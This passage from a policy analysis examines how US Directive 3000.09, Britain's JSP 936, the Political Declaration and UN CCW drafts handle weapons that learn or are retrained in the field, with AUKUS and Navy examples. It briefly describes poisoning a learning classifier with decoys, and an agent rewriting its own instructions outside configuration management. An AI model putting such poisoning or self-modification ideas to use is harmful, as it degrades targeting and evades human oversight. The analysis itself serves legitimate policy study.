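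The rule compares the modified weapon with the version that officials approved, rather than with the version before it, which matters when a system learns gradually. Suppose each of the 36 updates in a patrol changes the classifier's answer on 0.5% of test images. No single update looks substantial, but by the end of the patrol as many as 18% of the answers could differ from those of the approved model. A programme that compared each version only with the one before it could miss this change.

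Programmes have a lot of freedom in applying the rule. The directive provides for written records when a programme decides that its weapon belongs to an exempt category, but not when it decides that a modified weapon still falls under an old approval. A working group of officials can advise on whether a review is necessary, but only when a service or agency asks for advice.

Three senior officials cannot meet every ten minutes to review each substantial change to the patrol munition. They could instead approve a range of future behaviour at the outset, as some scholars propose for legal reviews, because the directive requires a new review only for changes outside the scope of the earlier approval. They would then need evidence about how the model learns as well as about its first version. Testers might run hundreds of simulated patrols, some with misleading vehicles along the route, and examine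 the model at the end of each. Each patrol would count as one trial, however many images the munition processed.

The reviewers must also check before fielding that there is a monitoring regime for changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use. Data inputs matter especially for a learning weapon because it learns from them. But a munition that attacks destroys its latest weights along with the target. Unless it transmits them first, which jamming may prevent, engineers can inspect only the munitions that return. Because those munitions found nothing to attack, their models would be a poor guide to the models in munitions that did.

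### Systems outside the directive

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines or any system that is not a weapon. Other policies may require tests for these systems, but Section 3 and the senior review do not apply to them.

The exclusion of unarmed platforms makes sense for a cargo drone, but it is harder to defend for a reconnaissance drone that learns to recognise vehicles and sends their positions to an armed drone. If the armed drone attacks those positions without an operator's involvement, officials could treat the two drones as one weapon system. If an operator approves each attack, the directive does not cover the reconnaissance drone, even though the operator may rely heavily on it to identify vehicles.

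Cyber software can also change quickly, and both versions of the directive exclude it. A program that learns to find its way through an enemy's network would need no senior review, even if it chose its own targets there.

The directive's most important exclusion is probably decision-support software. A language model that ranks targets for headquarters staff does not attack anything itself, so a change in its rankings, which can happen even without retraining, does not count as a new operating state of a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the directive should extend to software that directs weapons. They report that the deputy secretary of defense made the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, a permanent programme in March 2026.

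One proposed definition covers any agent, whether inside a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would include software that decides by itself to send out drones, but not a model that only recommends targets, because a person still has to approve each attack. A staff member who has to check 1,000 recommendations a day has less than a minute and a half for each, even working around the clock, and may do little more than confirm them. To cover that case, the department would have to count software as part of the weapon when operators routinely accept its advice, but routine acceptance is hard to define or measure.

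The 30-day rule in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy makes this gap matter more, because the commercial models it applies to are mostly useful for analysis and planning, which the directive does not cover. A new commercial model would very likely be a substantial change in the algorithms if it were put into a weapon that had been through a senior review. A programme that needed 60 days to test the model would have to miss the deadline or halve the testing.

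### The order to revise the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI, on 5 June 2026. It set the 90-day deadline for revising the directive, which fell on 3 September, and requires a further review every year. By early December no revised directive was publicly known, so the 2023 version remains the latest available guide to the rules.

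Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing careful governance to prioritizing rapid adoption. The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and supply the most advanced models "without delay", but it also requires testing and calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. An online learner would have difficulty meeting this definition if nobody could see the changes to its weights.

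The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from replacing the model behind a targeting tool without notice. The memorandum does not say whether a system that modifies itself is covered. Like "substantially" in the directive, "materially" also leaves open how large a change must be to count.

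Two further orders concern testing. The first gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for maintaining high-security systems after deployment. The second required other officials to plan for an AI test range, if money was available. The methods and the range could make repeated tests faster without lowering the standard, but a revised directive would still have to specify when a programme must use them.

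A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. Host countries might then close their bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an enemy a motive to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that had entered service too quickly. Gallego asked how the department would prevent this and whether it had assessed the threat.

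None of Gallego's six questions concerns learning after deployment, but such learning would strengthen his argument. An enemy can mislead a frozen classifier only with a disguise or decoy that already works on it. If the classifier keeps training on what it sees, the enemy can also try to change the model, for example by driving decoys through the munition's patrol area until the model learns a false pattern. The munition might then make a mistake later, somewhere else, with no decoy present.

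The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want a new command for autonomous weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and to "operationalize adaptation" as part of its mission. Hegseth wants it to have some of a military service's powers. The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for the main testing and monitoring duties. If the new command is to develop and modify its own weapons, a revised directive should assign it the same duties.

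### The Senate's proposals and the test office

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in the version of the annual defence bill it approved on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the language comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the rules do not seem intended to stop autonomous weapons.

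The bill would write the existing senior review into law, making it harder for a defence secretary to remove by revising the directive. It would set criteria for testing and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. Weapons would have to record target selection data and logic, and the department would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

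The Arms Control Association's account includes no separate rule for weapons that learn, but the requirement for records would affect them. A conventional weapon's selection logic is in its program, so one copy covers every attack. The patrol munition's logic is in its weights, which change as it learns, so it would have to transmit the weights it had at the moment of attack or store them somewhere that survived the explosion. The incident reports would also need to identify which weights each munition was using, since munitions that learn separately can develop different faults.

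Democratic members of Congress introduced several related bills at about the same time. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, whereas the committee's text prohibits its use only in the decision to launch or detonate one. The committee adopted substantial parts of another bill, proposed by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

None of this is law yet. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, and that on 30 June the House voted down the terms for debating its own version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but still compares it with the Senate committee's draft. Since the 1970s, the annual bill has become law an average of 45 days after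 the financial year begins on 1 October. In early December 2026, lawmakers were still considering additions to the FY2027 bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026).

The Senate's bill would make the test director responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the director's office by two thirds. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the whole request for military functions at about $1.07 trillion, so the cut is unlikely to reflect a general shortage of money.

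The services run most trials, so a smaller central office would not necessarily mean fewer trials. But the 2023 directive relies on the director to develop standards for testing changes, order tests of new operating states and decide how much data programmes collect after fielding. The 2012 directive required a regression test whether or not anyone ordered it. An office left with a third of its budget might still approve the initial test plans for major programmes, because those have fixed dates, but have no staff left to notice that a fielded weapon has changed.

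### Speed and caution

The case for faster approval is that keeping an old model in use can also cause harm. Bondar and Mande of CSIS write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. They report that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, so a weakness in drone software can affect much of the fighting. The Senate appropriators also complain that the US military has applied the lessons of recent wars slowly and incompletely.

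The directive already treats some risk as necessary. Under its definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. A programme need not seek the lowest possible risk, which would mean never attacking. Officials could therefore approve an imperfect update if the old model was worse.

A rough calculation shows when that would be reasonable. Suppose the current model attacks the wrong object 4 times in 1,000 attacks. Engineers have an update that probably reduces this to 2, but there is a one in ten chance that it has a hidden fault and raises the rate to 30. If the force releases it without further tests, the expected rate is

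0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8

which is worse than keeping the old model while testers look for the fault. If the enemy has introduced decoys that raise the old model's rate to 10, releasing the update at once is better than carrying on. Better still might be to have an operator confirm each target until the tests are complete. The figures are invented, but they show that officials need to know how badly the current model is doing, and they will not know unless someone is monitoring it.

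The evidence about Russia is weaker than it first appears. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. When they write about learning from every engagement, they seem to mean that the Russian force as a whole studies its results and improves its drones. A force can do that with frozen models if it collects data, retrains quickly and sends out new versions often. The comparison therefore supports faster field retraining much more than online learning.

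Their own recommendation is fairly cautious. They want American forces to begin experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises, and to analyse each mission systematically afterwards, so that operators understand where a system fails before it receives more freedom. Gallego could accept most of that. A test range that was always available, with a permanent team and a large stock of images, would let a programme check a new version in days rather than months. But it would cost money, and the proposed budget cuts the office that would set the standards for such tests.

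The Department of Defense could remove much of the uncertainty in the revised directive by adding a few sentences. It could specify that a change in weights is a change to the system, whoever or whatever makes it, and that programmes must measure its effect against the approved version. It could also require the senior reviewers to decide explicitly whether a weapon may learn in flight, and within what limits. Small updates could then go through quickly, because engineers would know in advance which results they had to show. Under the current text, a programme manager could justify treating every update as a new operating state, or treating none of them that way.

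## British and international policy on self-learning systems

In February 2023, a month after the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, the US government launched an international declaration on military AI that reused one of the directive's tests. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by that November.

Unlike Article 36, the declaration refers to systems that learn, as do British defence policy, a Chinese proposal for a ban and a draft that diplomats negotiated at the United Nations. None of these texts sets a numerical limit on how much a system may change before it must be approved again, but they would allow very different kinds of learning.

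### The Political Declaration

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures that endorsing states "should" implement. Under one of them, states should test military AI rigorously within its well-defined uses and throughout its life. For "self-learning or continuously updating" systems, they should also use "processes such as monitoring" to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes the whole declaration as non-binding guidelines.

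The clause seems to cover both online learning and field retraining. It applies to all military AI, including the reconnaissance drone and the target-ranking language model that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

Like the directive, the declaration does not define critical safety features, so it is unclear whether they include the ability to tell a lorry from a tank. If they include only functions such as the abort command, which engineers usually put in software that learning does not change, a state could comply with the clause while its target classifier got steadily worse. The declaration also does not specify whether a state should compare the system with the version it approved or with a more recent one.

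Monitoring can be slow to find a fault. Suppose an update makes a weapon ten times as likely to mistake a lorry for a tank, so that it errs once in 100 encounters instead of once in 1,000. A unit that checks 50 encounters a week has a 60% chance of finding no error in the first week. It would have to check about 300 encounters, which would take six weeks, to have a 95% chance of finding one. But a single error would be weak evidence that the update had made the weapon worse, because the old version would have had about a 25% chance of making at least one error over the same 300 encounters.

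Two other measures in the declaration help a little. States should give each system explicit, well-defined uses, so a model that drifts into a new role is no longer covered by its tests. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration therefore permits online learning, provided that someone monitors the system and can switch it off. Endorsing states promised to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and Britain has published a good deal.

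### What Britain requires when AI changes

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers nearly all AI that the ministry builds or buys for a defence need, including target recognition and decision support, but exempts uses such as low-risk office software. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

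| Situation | What the ministry requires | Force |
|---|---|---|
| A system is expected to learn online | Plan how to control the learning and keep confidence in the system | Should |
| AI is updated, for example with new training data | Test existing and new behaviour, and check for catastrophic forgetting and drift | Must |
| A team reuses or retrains an existing model | The risk owner first makes sure they have the information to understand the risk | Must |
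| A system is in use | Monitor its performance and its surroundings at an appropriate rate | Must |
| A system behaves outside acceptable bounds | Take it out of use until the appropriate level has reviewed it | Must |

These rules are clear and fairly strict about field retraining. A team that retrained a drone's classifier on new footage would have to repeat the old tests, add new ones and satisfy the risk owner before using the retrained classifier. The rules would also apply to the rapid retraining that Britain has tried with Australia and the United States under their AUKUS security partnership.

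The rules in JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, are harder to apply to online learning. The ministry mentions online learning by name only in the planning clause, which is a recommendation. But the compulsory rule on updates makes no exception for systems that update themselves. Read literally, it requires tests of every new set of weights, including those a patrol munition produces in flight. The ministry presumably did not intend to ban online learning, since it assumes in the planning clause that some systems will learn while deployed. A project team could try to satisfy both clauses with automatic tests on board, though JSP 936 does not specify whether the tests must finish before an update takes effect.

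Another rule requires teams to keep all data that influences an AI system's output under configuration management, with controls that match those on the system itself. The rule appears in a passage about machine learning data, but its wording would also cover changes that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as notes that a language model agent saves and later reads. If the ministry enforced it that way, an agent could not rewrite its own instructions outside configuration management. The rule would also require a learning drone to keep a record of the images it trained on.

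The ministry recognises that people adapt too. Where a crew and an AI system learn from each other in training, each team needs its own assurance. Twenty crews that each trained with their own copy of the same software would need twenty assessments, and a crew that swapped aircraft might need another.

### Who accepts the risk in Britain, and for how long

The person who owns a risk must judge whether the evidence is good enough. Each major part of the ministry, such as the Royal Navy, must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a system passes from developers to an operational unit, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

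The level of approval required depends on an ethical risk assessment, which covers physical harm among other risks. The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, handles critical and severe risks, or passes them to ministers in exceptional cases. A body that oversees the whole department handles major risks, and individual services can approve moderate and minor ones.

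Assessors rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This could make a learning weapon seem safer than it is. If its on-board test is supposed to catch nearly every bad update, the residual risk may look moderate, and the rating will not show how much depends on that one test.

The ministry sets no expiry date for an approval. Teams must repeat the assessment when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest that the overall risk has changed. If the rating rises from moderate to major, the decision moves up a level. It is less clear whether anyone must reapprove the system if the rating stays the same. The senior boards must give the second permanent under secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, but this covers an organisation's AI as a whole and does not renew the approval of a particular weapon.

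"Outputs" is a clearer word than the directive's "algorithms", because a classifier that began to mistake farm trailers for tanks would be producing different outputs, whether or not its code had changed. But the ministry lets the project decide how large a change must be to count as material. The ministry's detailed guidance on ethical risk is in the second part of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory, lists that part as unavailable to the public, so outsiders can't tell how large a change would raise a system's rating.

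The ministry offers one benchmark that legal reviewers lack. Where AI replaces people or older equipment, a team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This argument works well for a first approval but less well for updates. Suppose operators misidentify 10 objects in 1,000, the approved model misidentifies 2, and an update raises that to 6. The updated model still outperforms the operators but makes three times as many errors as the model it replaces. Tests under the rule on existing behaviour should reveal this, provided that nobody treats the comparison with operators as the only test.

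The ministry accepts that assurance will be too difficult for some applications, and says teams "must not" adopt AI in those cases. It names adaptive behaviour as one source of the difficulty. The cover note is more lenient, describing JSP 936 as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state" and allowing teams that cannot yet comply to instead understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

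### China's "evolution" criterion

Britain would judge a learning weapon by the evidence for it. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China has proposed treating a certain kind of learning as one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

In a working paper, China (2022) gave unacceptable autonomous weapons five basic characteristics:

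- lethality, meaning that the weapon carries enough of a charge to kill
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate killing, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations

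China had used the same traits in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* recounts. By 2022 it used them to describe only the unacceptable ones.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes the five characteristics as "a package". A weapon would have to have all of them:

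unacceptable = lethal AND autonomous AND unstoppable AND indiscriminate AND evolving

The only reading of the ban that makes much sense is that a weapon must have all five traits. If one were enough, every weapon under discussion would be banned for lethality alone, and the other four traits would be redundant. But requiring all five makes the ban extremely narrow, since it covers only one of the 32 possible combinations of having or lacking each trait.

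The patrol munition would easily fall outside the ban. It is lethal, it works without human control, and its learning may well exceed what its makers expected. But its designers gave it a target category and a return flight, so it does not kill regardless of target. Even without those limits, a working abort command would exempt it. China described the list as "not limited to" these five traits, but if they are treated as a package, each extra trait adds a condition that a weapon must meet, so a longer list would ban fewer weapons.

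Any weapon that met all five conditions would already be unlawful, because humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate weapons whether or not they learn. A new ban could still go further by forbidding states to develop such a weapon as well as to use it. Canada raised a different concern, that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal weapons.

China's evolution criterion is more useful on its own than as part of the package. It compares what a weapon has learned with what people expected it to learn, much as some legal scholars separate improving an approved function from changing it. To apply it, a state would need a record of those expectations written before the weapon entered service. Otherwise a developer could claim afterwards to have expected whatever the weapon learned. The criterion also covers only expanded functions. A munition that lost the ability to recognise ambulances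 through catastrophic forgetting would have become more dangerous, but it would not have evolved in China's sense because it gained no function.

### The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The ban would depend on a weapon's effects, whatever technology produces them.

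Online learning alone would not bring a weapon under this ban. A missile whose autopilot adjusts a few gains in flight is learning online, but its crew can predict its effects well enough if it can hit only the target they chose or the empty sea around it. The patrol munition is different because its learning changes which objects it attacks. After six hours and 36 updates, the commander may no longer be able to predict what it will treat as an armoured vehicle, and therefore who is in danger.

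Restrictions on use could keep even that weapon outside the ban, since the ICRC's wording covers a weapon's use as well as its design. If the munition searched a stretch of desert where only enemy vehicles were moving, a change in its classifier could waste ammunition but would pose little danger to civilians. A commander could use it there but would have to ground it near a town, where the same software would fall under the ban.

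It would also matter whether the munition kept what it learned, because the effects of online learning are practical to predict from tests only if they are erased between patrols. If the munition returned to its approved weights after each patrol, testers could run 300 simulated patrols with learning switched on. If none ended in an unlawful attack, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such patrols would. The result would hold for every patrol in conditions like the simulated ones, because each would start from the same weights. If the munition instead carried its learning from one patrol to the next, those trials would reveal almost nothing about its fortieth patrol. To reach the same confidence about that patrol, testers would have to simulate 300 separate histories of 40 patrols each, or 12,000 patrols.

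Explanation is the hardest requirement to meet in the ICRC's proposal. If it means giving the reason for each identification, most weapons that use neural networks would fail, including those with frozen models. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts in JSP 936 that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision, and relies on tests of overall performance instead. If it is enough to explain why the weapon's effects stay within certain limits, a frozen classifier with a narrow operating area could pass. The ICRC's phrase "sufficiently explained" allows either standard, so states would have to decide which one they mean.

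### Learning and modification in the UN draft

Unlike the ICRC, the countries in the CCW talks wanted a text that all of them could accept. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked for three years on "elements" of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, has three provisions that bear on learning.

| Subject | Wording in December 2025 | Force |
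|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable effects | No use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires | Prohibition |
| Learning during a mission | The system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning" | Should |
| Changes to an existing weapon | Legal review of modifications with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or anticipated effects | Should |

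The prohibition resembles the ICRC's but is less strict. It requires a state to be able to anticipate and limit what the weapon does, but does not require anyone to explain it.

The second provision addresses online learning more directly than anything else in these texts. It aims to prevent changes, while the Political Declaration relies on monitoring to detect them. A state that followed the provision would have to show before the mission that the weapon could not significantly alter its parameters. For a large network that trains in flight, this would probably mean putting the parameters in separate software that the network cannot change.

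How this applies to learning depends on what counts as a mission parameter, which the draft does not define. The obvious candidates are the limits it lists elsewhere on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The patrol munition's orders might be to attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley for six hours. Learning would not change those orders, so on a narrow reading the munition could retrain its classifier any number of times. On a broader reading, the target type is whatever the classifier accepts in practice, so a munition that learns to accept trailers has modified it. The broader reading fits the purpose better, because a limit on targets is of little use if the weapon can change what counts as a target.

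Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports unease in January about continuously updated AI and about the word "significantly". According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the experts' session in September, Turkey's delegate interpreted the provision as not ruling out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. That would leave room for an adaptive autopilot, which seems harmless, but it could also leave room for a learning classifier if the authorisation specified only "armoured vehicles".

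The third provision applies to field retraining and resolves some of the questions that the US directive leaves open. It covers modifications that affect how the weapon finds and attacks targets, so a retrained classifier could need a review even if its intended mission had stayed the same. It does not specify who must make the modification, so it could also cover a weapon that changed itself. However, a lawyer could review that change only after it had happened, so online learning has to be handled mainly under the second provision.

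### From "significant" to "material"

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts, records delegates in Geneva debating how large a change should lead to a new review. By September they were discussing the word "substantial", which concerned Mexico and Belgium. Britain proposed "material" because lawyers who review weapons know the term better, and Mozambique agreed that it would be clearer. The chair used "material" throughout the revised draft of 3 September. In the transcript of that session, which the United Nations also published, he explains that words like "substantially" are unhelpfully ambiguous.

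"Material" is somewhat better than "significant". An engineer could reasonably call a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.3% insignificant, but a lawyer would consider it material if the errors were attacks on ambulances. "Material" still doesn't set a numerical threshold. The delegates also did not discuss whether a state should compare a modified weapon with the version it reviewed or with the version immediately before the modification.

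Some delegations wanted to delete the provision on modifications or merge it with the general duty to review new weapons. Ukraine's forces adapt their drones within days, but its delegate defended the provision as an important safeguard against misuse. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep it.

States argued for longer about predictability. Several wanted the text to require that weapons be predictable, explainable and traceable. Britain replied that none of these words has a distinct legal meaning, and suggested "sufficiently" predictable. France and Australia also wanted a qualifier. In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that the law already requires predictability without using the disputed word, because an attacker cannot take precautions or weigh civilian harm without foreseeing the effects of an attack. They argued that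 the draft does the same by prohibiting weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. They also proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct what a weapon did.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, as their chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries took part in the agreement. However, Turkey declared before the adoption that the elements create no new obligations, and that even the passages with "must" bind each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its own reading the text would not oblige it to review a modified weapon unless some other rule of international law did.

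### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts sent their text to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a legally binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

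The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only at the end whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Ziegler (2026) is similarly sober about the result in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

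A binding CCW rule on weapons that learn is unlikely before the end of 2028. A dispute over whether states need new law at all held up the treaty mandate. The provisions on learning were a small part of that dispute, so they have a fair chance of staying in the next draft. The experts could improve them with little effort by defining mission parameters to include what a weapon will accept as a target, and by requiring states to compare each modified version with the one they last reviewed. Even a non-binding text with those two additions would give weapons reviewers more guidance than Article 36 does now.

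## Retraining and learning in the field: target recognition and jamming

The UN draft would restrict weapons that learn during a mission, but armed forces have described very few systems that do so. The best-known example is a trial at Upavon airfield in southern England on 28 April 2023, where Australia, Britain and the United States retrained target-recognition models for drones already in the air. The US Navy and Ukraine retrain models between missions for use in real operations. Some experimental jammers learn in flight how to block radars or radios they have not encountered before.

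### The Upavon trial

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised the trial under the AUKUS partnership. More than 70 service personnel, civilian staff and contractors took part, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). The drones flew as a swarm and tried to detect and track military vehicles. Britain supplied the Blue Bear Ghost and Australia the Boeing/Insitu CT220. The United States sent researchers from Air Force and Army organisations, but the ministry did not name an American drone. The ground vehicles included a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a hired self-propelled gun and an OT-90, a troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) describes the flight as a surveillance mission, so the drones were not attacking the vehicles.

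The retraining was meant to improve the models' performance on known targets and let them identify new ones, according to Forces News' *Aukus looks to drive AI into military capabilities*. A recognition model typically draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a label and a confidence score. To add a new vehicle, someone collects pictures of it, then marks and labels it in each one. Engineers then train the model further, starting from its existing weights. If they adjust only some of the weights, using a few hundred pictures, this can take minutes rather than days, and they can send the result to a drone by radio.

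Both governments called the process "live retraining". According to the Australian announcement, it took place "at the edge", which means near the source of the data rather than in a distant data centre. That could be on a processor inside the drone or on a laptop beside the runway. The process was online learning if the drone retrained its own model and began using it without anyone's approval, but very fast field retraining if engineers retrained the model on the ground and transmitted it to the drone in flight.

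The second explanation is more likely. Hugh Jeffrey, an Australian defence official, credited teams of researchers and operators with developing, testing and evaluating the models. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* also interprets the trial as a step towards reprogramming algorithms and uploading them to drones during a mission. But the British summary refers to "vehicles retrained in flight", which could mean that the training ran on board. The announcements contain little else that a certifier would want to know.

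| Question | What the two governments disclosed |
|---|---|
| Where did the training run? | "At the edge", with no location given |
| Who labelled the new images? | No information |
| Who released the updates to the drones? | No information |
| What did the teams check first? | They applied "test and evaluation processes", with no details |
| How often did the models err before and after? | No information |

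The missing details about labelling matter because a tired analyst might mislabel only a few vehicles, while software that creates its own labels could repeat one error hundreds of times.

Error rates would also need some explanation, because the trial used only a few vehicles. If engineers filmed the gun hired for the trial in the morning, retrained the model and tested it on the same gun in the afternoon, the model could pass by recognising that gun's paint or the grass around it. A fairer test would use another gun of the same type in a different place, along with farm machinery that the model might mistake for it. The engineers would also have to check that the model still recognised the tank.

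The partners exchanged models as well as retraining them. According to Jeffrey, they shared the new targets "immediately". This is useful in combat because all three forces can then recognise a vehicle that one country's drone has seen. But it leaves the receiving country little time to run its own tests. A model that works with the Ghost's camera may do worse with the CT220's, and a wrong label added by one team would spread to the others. British policy in JSP 936 requires the risk owner to have enough information about a reused model, which would be hard to provide between two passes over a target.

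The Upavon experiment is a weak precedent for approval in any case. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. The experiment would therefore not have needed the review the directive requires before fielding, even if the drones had been armed.

The partners held a second trial in the United States in February and March 2024, according to Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*. This time the drones let a human operator locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground. *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, a British government news story from that August, reports that an AUKUS team "retrained and deployed AI onto the platforms". People clearly released the new models, so this was field retraining. The government planned to put the technology on national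 platforms "once proven", so it was still experimental more than a year after Upavon.

### Project AMMO and the search for mines

The US Navy has made field retraining much more routine with underwater drones that search for mines. Their models have to distinguish explosives from objects such as fish traps in sonar images, which is harder because a mine looks different on sand than among rocks. In a 2024 Bloomberg report, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave the example of a model that has to adapt from the waters off Hawaii to the Red Sea.

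The office began Project AMMO with the Navy in 2022 to speed up these changes. It hired five software companies, while established developers such as Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory continued to build the recognition models. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* describes the main steps. Software monitors the deployed models and brings data back from the drones. Engineers retrain the models, convert them to run on the drones' hardware, validate them and redeploy them.

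One of the companies, Fiddler, supplied software that looks for drift without labels. It represents each image as a vector and compares the vectors from recent missions with earlier ones. If the new vectors fall in a different region, engineers know conditions have changed. However, a stretch of harmless silt could trigger a warning, while a new type of mine that resembles a familiar rock might not. The method helps engineers decide where to look, but they still need labelled images to find out whether the model is wrong.

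In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. Edwards reports in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* that the tools cut update time by 97%. Later accounts give similar figures, but these do not always measure the same thing.

| Account | What it measures | Before | After |
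|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit, as reported by Verdict | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days |
| Bloomberg, 2024 | Deploying a model | 6 months | Less than a week |
| Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) | Retraining a model | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino, 2026 | Deploying a model | 6 months | 6 days |

Domino, another of the five companies, stands to gain from the largest figure, but the accounts all describe a reduction from months to days. Software updates used to wait for hardware maintenance. Now the Navy can transmit a new model when a drone surfaces, without lifting the drone out of the water. Much of the time saved may therefore come from faster delivery, which needn't involve less testing.

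The project has grown quickly from its first contracts, which had a ceiling of $7.5 million. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) reports that the next award extended the work beyond mines. In April 2026, while American forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), a Domino executive claims that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. This example is hypothetical and comes from the seller, so it does not show that the Navy had retrained a drone for the strait. The Navy did not immediately comment.

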